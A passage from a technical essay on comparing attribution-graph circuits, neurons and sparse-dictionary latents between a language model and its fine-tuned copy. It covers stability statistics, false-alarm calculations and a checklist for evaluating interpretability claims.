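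Taking the cosine between a neuron's weights in the two models, as in the earlier check for shared axes, avoids that problem. *H-Neurons* (2025), which studies neurons associated with hallucination, turns this into a drift score, with separate values for what a neuron reads and what it writes:

$$\Delta_i^{\text{read}}=1-\cos(u_{i,0},u_{i,1}),\qquad \Delta_i^{\text{write}}=1-\cos(o_{i,0},o_{i,1}).$$

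In a gated MLP, $g_i$ needs the same check because a neuron can start firing on different inputs while both values stay at zero.

### Circuits made of neurons

Researchers turned to learned dictionaries both because neurons have mixed meanings and because circuits built from neurons seemed too large to be useful. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier work measured neurons in the wrong place. That work used the MLP's output vector, whose axes have no special role. When Arora, Wu and colleagues used the activations $a_i$ instead, they got circuits about 100 times smaller.

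They score each neuron by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation. To make the gradient less noisy, they compute it in a linear approximation that freezes the gate's nonlinearity along with the parts of the model that an attribution graph freezes. They then test the selected neurons in the original model by setting all the others to their average activations.

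When Llama 3.1 8B had to choose between "are" and "is" after prompts such as "The parents", about 200 of its neurons reproduced almost all of its preference for the right verb. Circuits built from SAE latents were no sparser. The number of edges was harder to reduce, since keeping a little over 80% of the preference took about 100,000 of them.

Arora and colleagues also traced how the instruction-tuned version names the capital of the state containing Dallas. The method returned 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with clear descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Scaling a group's activations up or down changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. For most of 50 such questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron could switch the top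 answer from the capital to the state.

This circuit needs no dictionary, but it is harder to read. The 23 neurons were selected by hand, and Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Their follow-up, *ADAG* (2026), groups the neurons and describes the groups automatically. Grouping can bring back the correspondence problem, because groups made separately for a base model and its copy would have to be matched. Using the base model's groups for both avoids this, but may miss neurons that have joined a different group, much as a frozen dictionary misses new features.

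The sign of a neuron's activation also matters. A latent's activation is either zero or positive, but a neuron's can also be strongly negative, in which case the neuron writes the opposite direction. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) therefore describes each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. A comparison of two models needs to do the same, or it could count neuron 500 being active in both as agreement when the neuron has opposite effects.

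### Transcoder latents that copy neurons

Some learned latents are close to individual neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 public transcoders and counted a latent as neuron-aligned if its encoder and decoder both had cosine similarity with the same neuron above a threshold, usually 0.6 or 0.7. They treated each neuron as two units, one for each sign of its activation. The direction a neuron reads is approximately $u_i+g_i$ when its activation is strongly positive and $u_i-g_i$ when it is strongly negative.

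Neuron-aligned latents are a minority of most dictionaries, but they fire often. Two thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B, they made up 8.9% of one transcoder's latents and 63.8% of its activity. Their share of activity depends on the threshold and the transcoder. At a threshold of 0.7, it ranged from 14% to 59% when averaged over the second half of each model's layers. In attribution graphs, neuron-aligned latents made up around 40% or more of the nodes in the last third of the layers and at most a third in the early layers.

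Neuron-aligned latents also account for most of the similarity between the transcoders' local behaviour and the MLP's. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared each transcoder's Jacobian with that of the MLP. The Jacobian is a matrix that describes how the output responds to small changes in the input. On Gemma 3 4B, the cosine between the two matrices was about 0.3. Neuron-aligned latents alone gave the same value, and the remaining latents gave only about 0.05. This comparison covers only small changes, so the other latents may still matter when a researcher removes or strengthens them.

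A separate test replaced each MLP with its most active neurons plus one trained linear correction per layer. The resulting model matched the original's next-token probabilities more closely than the transcoders did, although it reconstructed the MLPs' outputs less accurately. Without the correction, it did badly on Gemma 3 4B.

Neuron-aligned latents, which made up a large share of the recurring transcoder latents, are also the most likely to recur when the dictionary is retrained. The difference was even larger for two SAEs trained on MLP outputs with different seeds, where 83.4% of neuron-aligned latents recurred, compared with 1.2% of the rest. However, in one JumpReLU transcoder with 262,000 latents, about 67,000 recurred but only 13,000 were neuron-aligned.

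This suggests a way to match latents between a base model and its copy. If each model's transcoder has a latent aligned with the positive side of neuron 500, the two latents probably correspond. Nobody seems to have tested this on a model and its fine-tuned copy, and the cosines would have to be well above 0.7, because two directions that each have a cosine of 0.7 with a third can be perpendicular to each other. If both cosines are 0.95, the two directions have a cosine of at least 0.8 with each other. The latents may also cover only part of what the neuron does, since on one layer they typically fired about a third as often as their neurons.

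### What neurons miss

Transcoders did much better than neurons on specific phrases. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 common word pairs, such as "public health", and found the single unit in the first six layers that best detected each one. On Gemma 3 4B, the text that most strongly activated the chosen transcoder latent contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases, while for neurons it almost never did. There may likewise be no single neuron for a feature as specific as "accountant". A comparison of neurons would then show small changes in many units and no accountant node.

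Neurons are easiest to interpret at their strongest activations, where a language model could tell apart examples from two neurons about as well as examples from two latents. Across the full range of activations, it did noticeably worse with neurons. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three neurons with mixed meanings were active in one layer, none of them specific to red. The transcoder had latents that combined two to four neurons and responded to red alone. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how much the original model uses such features.

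### When an index stays and the meaning moves

Studies of fine-tuning report different amounts of change in neurons' activity. *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (2025) compared activation patterns layer by layer in three model families and found only small differences. *Unveiling Instruction-Specific Neurons & Experts* (2025) selected the neurons specific to one instruction and found that this set changed markedly. Both findings can be true, because fine-tuning can change the few neurons that matter for an instruction while most others behave as before. The neurons in the circuit under study therefore need to be checked separately.

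The risk is greater over a long training run. *Representational drift in a code model* (2026) tracks the neurons that respond most to programming syntax, such as the keyword "for". The model's loss on this syntax reaches its minimum within the first 4% of pretraining, but the set of neurons that respond most to it never stops changing. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports more stability. In later layers, over 90% of the neurons with counterparts in models trained from other seeds still had counterparts at later checkpoints. But these neurons are only about 5% of the total, and a neuron and its counterpart could both change meaning while still matching each other.

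A neuron can also change role while its weights stay the same, if earlier layers start writing something else in the direction it reads. And a feature can stay the same even if the neurons that write it change. Suppose two neurons each write 1 unit of the "accountant" direction in the base model, and after fine-tuning one writes 0.4 and the other 1.6. A neuron-by-neuron comparison would show two changes of 60%, although later layers still receive 2 units. Measuring the MLP's total output in that direction would show no change, but the researcher would first need a reliable "accountant" direction, perhaps from a probe trained on labelled examples.

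## What can be claimed when two circuits differ

Two attribution graphs almost always differ. This alone shows only that the graphs have different nodes and edges with these dictionaries and on this prompt. A claim about the models needs more evidence, and how much more depends on which of the four readings of "changed" the researcher means. The table lists the readings from least to most evidence required, with wording that the evidence supports for each. All numbers are invented.

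| Claim about the feature | Evidence | Controls | Wording that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is active on different inputs | Activations of one latent, or of a well-matched pair, on the same texts in both models | A retrained dictionary of the base model; reconstruction error on the new inputs | "On these texts, the latent fires on job descriptions only in the copy." |
| It writes a different direction | Shared axes, and a partner chosen by activity | The same measurement after retraining or adapting the dictionary on the unchanged model | "The direction turned by 30 degrees, compared with 8 when only the dictionary changed." |
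| It has different edges or influence | Removals in both original models on the same prompts, with each latent also removed from the other model | Redrawn prompts; a check for changed attention | "Removing the latent makes 'an' less likely in the copy and has little effect in the base model." |
| It exists in only one model | No counterpart in several dictionaries, at several widths, among small groups of latents or with a probe | The latent's stability; the number of latents searched | "We found no counterpart in five dictionaries of the base model, or with a probe." |

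The claim that a feature exists in only one of the models comes last because it rests on failing to find a counterpart in the other. Each further failed search makes the claim only somewhat more likely, and one good counterpart in any dictionary refutes it.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after an experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to emotions, because it did not correct for the number of comparisons. The paper argues that interpretability has the same weakness, and that researchers should state whether a claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic. The first two rows of the table are descriptive claims and the third is causal. A common mistake is to use evidence for one kind of claim to support another, such as showing that a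 probe can read "accountant" from the activations and reporting that the model uses it.

### Several dictionaries for each model

The basic design is to train several dictionaries on each model with identical settings and different seeds. With four per model, there are 6 pairs within the base model, 6 within the copy and 16 between the two. Suppose the average matching scores are 0.70, 0.66 and 0.60, respectively. The within-model average is 0.68, so fine-tuning might explain the gap of 0.08.

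These 28 pairs are not independent, because they share dictionaries. A permutation test accounts for this by shuffling which dictionaries are assigned to the base model. Eight dictionaries can be split into two groups of four in 35 ways, so if the models did not differ, the true grouping would have a 1 in 35 chance (about 3%) of giving the largest gap. With three dictionaries per model there are only ten groupings, so even the best possible result would occur by chance 10% of the time.

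A single fine-tuned copy also can't show what the fine-tuning data does in general, because a second run on the same data could produce different features. Testing this requires several copies, each with its own dictionaries. *PhysSAE* (2026) uses a similar nested design for networks that solve differential equations, training networks from several seeds for each equation and three SAEs for each network. The latents of two SAEs for the same network matched poorly, with an average cosine of about 0.35, but the paper's measure of causal localisation was stable across networks, so a coarse result can be reproducible even when the individual latents aren't.

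### A latent that seems to have vanished

Suppose one dictionary of the base model has an "auditor" latent, and none of three dictionaries of the copy has a match for it. Let $p$ be the latent's stability, estimated from further dictionaries of the base model. If fine-tuning changed nothing, each of the copy's dictionaries would lack the latent with probability $1-p$, and all three would lack it with probability

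$$(1-p)^3.$$

For $p=0.3$ this is 34%, so the absence means very little. For $p=0.95$ it is 0.0125%, or 1 in 8,000.

A false-alarm probability of 0.000125 is convincing if the researcher chose the "auditor" latent in advance. If they found it by screening 16,384 latents of the same stability, they should expect about two false alarms, since 16,384 × 0.000125 ≈ 2. Less stable latents cause far more, and 1,000 latents with a stability of 0.3 would produce an expected 343 with three dictionaries. It is therefore best to select the stable latents before looking at the copy's dictionaries. The expected number of false alarms should also be compared with the number of latents that pass the screen, because two false alarms would leave most of 20 latents credible but not most of three.

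The calculation assumes that the training runs are independent, as Gerasimov and colleagues do when they treat the number of reappearances as binomial. Training choices shared across runs can break this assumption. If the copy's three dictionaries all train on a text sample that barely mentions auditors, all three may lack the latent for the same reason. Even a 2% chance of such a shared fault is 160 times the calculated 0.0125%. Dependence between latents is less harmful because the expected number of false alarms is still two, although they may cluster.

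The stability is also an estimate. A latent that reappears in five out of five further base dictionaries could still have a stability as low as 0.55 (the lower 95% confidence limit), which would raise the probability of three absences to 9%. If it reappears in twenty out of twenty, the lower limit is 0.86 and the probability at that limit is 0.3%.

Suppose the "auditor" latent survives all this. Chance is then an unlikely explanation, but the copy may still have the feature. There are three things to check:

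- **Splitting.** If fine-tuning made the subject more common, all three of the copy's dictionaries could split the latent, so their agreement doesn't rule this out. The search for a small matching group, described earlier, tests for it.
- **A shared subspace.** The copy's latents may cover the same region along other directions. One can measure how much of the "auditor" direction's squared length lies in the span of a few of them. In 768 dimensions, a random direction has on average 1.3% of its squared length in a given ten-dimensional subspace, but 65% in one of 500 dimensions, so only a small subspace is informative. Searching for the best ten latents raises the chance level, so the same search should also be run on random directions.
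- **Equal effects.** The researcher removes the latent from the base model and the candidate group from the copy, then applies the output test to the two changes. If they agree, the copy still has something that does the same job.

A crosscoder needs a similar check, since about two thirds of the apparently chat-only latents in one L1 crosscoder for Gemma were not really chat-only. If every check fails to find a counterpart, it would be fair to write, "Three dictionaries of the copy contain no counterpart, single or grouped, to a latent that reappeared in 19 of 20 dictionaries of the base model." The copy could still represent auditors in a way that none of these dictionaries captured.

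### From one latent to a path

A claim about a circuit depends on several latents. Suppose each latent on a four-node path has a 0.7 chance of matching a latent in another dictionary of the same model, and the matches are independent. The whole path then matches with probability $0.7^4$, or 24%, so about three quarters of such paths would seem to change even without any fine-tuning. For the whole path to match 95% of the time, each latent would have to match almost 99% of the time.

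Matches along a path may not be independent. If half of all four-latent paths consist of latents with a stability of 0.95 and the other half of latents with a stability of 0.45, the average stability is 0.7. Independent matches at that average would make 24% of paths match, but in this case 43% do. Both percentages are based only on nodes, and two matched nodes can still have different edges.

Li measured how much of a real graph is preserved when the SAE seed changes. One-to-one matching reproduced little of the graph, with the 0.22 score mentioned earlier. Writing each direction of one SAE as a combination of a few directions from the other raised the score to 0.57, so much of the apparent disagreement came from requiring one-to-one matches. Only a fifth of the decoder directions could be written using a single latent from the other seed.

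An attribution graph shows only active latents, which causes a further loss. For the part of the graph on the first SAE's active latents, the combinations scored 0.85 when they could use any of the second SAE's latents, but 0.47 when limited to active ones. Most of this loss came from latents just below the activation cutoff, since adding back the tenth of inactive latents closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of it, compared with 11% for a random tenth. Before reporting that a node disappeared from the copy's graph, a researcher should therefore check how far its counterpart fell below the cutoff.

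A node that crosses the cutoff may also matter little to the model's answer. When Li intervened on latents in a test of subject-verb agreement, the latents that became active at the next layer accounted for only 8% of the effect on the output.

Redundancy can make two similar models appear to have different circuits. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes overdetermination, where several pathways are each sufficient for the same behaviour. The base model and the copy might both reach "an" through either "financial" or "records". If pruning keeps one pathway in the first graph and the other in the second, fine-tuning will seem to have replaced the mechanism. To rule this out, the researcher can test each pathway in both models, even if it appears in only one graph.

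### How much circuits vary within one model

Circuits also change from prompt to prompt. Li and Subramani (2026) measured this in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* on six tasks with 1,000 prompts each. They paired every prompt with an altered version that had a different answer, estimated how much each unit contributed to the difference, and took the top 10% of units as that prompt's circuit. They defined the task's circuit as the units that appear in at least half of the prompts' circuits.

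They then measured consistency and specificity. Consistency is the average share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. Specificity is how much more a task's accuracy falls when they remove its own circuit than when they remove another task's. For Gemma 2 2B, they compared whole components, neurons, and latents from public SAEs, which have about 16,000 latents at each of 26 layers.

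| Unit | Consistency | Specificity (share of original accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLPs | 91% to 100%, depending on the task | −0.2% |
| MLP neurons | 9.4% on average | 29.7% |
| SAE latents | 17.3% on average | 28.3% |

Li and Subramani found that circuits made of components were nearly the same for every prompt, but removing another task's circuit hurt performance as much as removing the task's own. Circuits made of latents were specific to their task, but most latents in any one prompt's circuit appeared in fewer than half of the others. Consistency at this threshold was 41% for addition and between 2% and 5% for logic and two sets of science questions. When the threshold was three quarters, no task exceeded 8.4%. Using SAEs four times as wide changed little on the three tasks they tried, so changing the dictionary size may not solve the problem.

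In one task, the model must complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. Removing the 256 latents in the task's circuit left accuracy at 100%, while removing each prompt's own circuit made the correct name far less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared latents encode the sentence template and that the latents that select the name vary with the prompt. A comparison of two models that keeps only the latents common to many prompts could therefore miss those that determine the answer.

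These results come from varying the prompt, so they aren't a baseline for comparing two models on the same prompt. They do limit what can be concluded from one prompt. If the "accountant" latent gains an edge on one sentence about financial records, the claim should be about that sentence until the researcher has tested others. The SAE results are also preliminary, since they cover one model and tasks with short answers, and the circuits are not transcoder graphs.

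The method used to find circuits also affects how much they differ. Li and Subramani compared two ways of scoring components across five models. The circuits the two methods found for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical, while the circuits one method found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. Using one method for the base model and another for the copy could therefore produce a larger difference than switching tasks.

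In OLMo-2-1B, an open model with public checkpoints, circuits were most consistent across prompts within the first 32 billion training tokens and varied more afterward. Comparing checkpoints on only a few prompts could therefore make this variation look like a change in mechanism. Control prompts can remove some false differences, as they did for Friedman and Song's factual edits.

### Groups and subspaces as coarser units

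If individual latents are too unreliable, a researcher can compare groups of them. Suppose each node of the four-node path is a group of five latents, and a group matches when at least three of the five reappear. If each latent reappears independently with probability 0.7, a group matches 84% of the time. The whole path then matches 49% of the time, about twice as often as a path of single latents.

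Both models need the same grouping rule, or the groups themselves will need matching. Groups of latents in an attribution graph are usually called "supernodes". *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) offers one rule for forming them, which clusters latents by how strongly they respond to a small, fixed set of prompts. Running the same prompts through the base model and the copy would give groups with comparable definitions, although latents near the boundary between two groups may still move from one to the other.

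A subspace is coarser still. The researcher measures how much of each model's activation lies in a region that covers several related jobs, rather than looking for a counterpart to "auditor", then removes that part and observes the effect. The result doesn't depend on how a dictionary divides the region. There is some evidence that such regions are reproducible. Gerasimov and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise unstable latents from their directions in one SAE, and it worked almost equally well on SAEs from other seeds.

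Coarser units can hide the change that matters. Suppose a group of latents for finance jobs carries 10% of the influence on "an" in both models. In the base model, "auditor" carries 8% and "accountant" 2%, and in the copy these shares are reversed. Comparing the groups would show no change. Similarly, a feature can rotate within a subspace without changing the subspace's total influence. In the results for whole components, which are the extreme case, circuits become very reliable but no longer distinguish addition from science questions.

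A claim about how two circuits differ is best stated in terms of the smallest unit that reliably reappears when only the dictionary changes. For example, if a group of latents for finance jobs reliably reappears but its individual latents don't, the claim should be that the group's latents together promote "an" more strongly in the copy, even if the most active one is labeled "accountant".

### A checklist for a published claim

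- Does the claim concern activity, direction, influence or existence, and did the researchers measure that property?
- How many dictionaries did they train for each model, and how often does the latent reappear when only the dictionary changes?
- Did they choose the latent in advance? If they searched for it, how many false alarms should the search produce?
- Did they look for a counterpart at other widths, among small groups and just below the activation cutoff?
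- Did they choose the matching latent without using the property that they say changed?
- Did they use the same prompts, dictionary settings and circuit-finding method for both models, and does the result hold on new prompts?
- If the claim is about influence, did they intervene in both original models?
- Does the conclusion name the unit they tested, or does it turn a result about a group into a claim about one feature?
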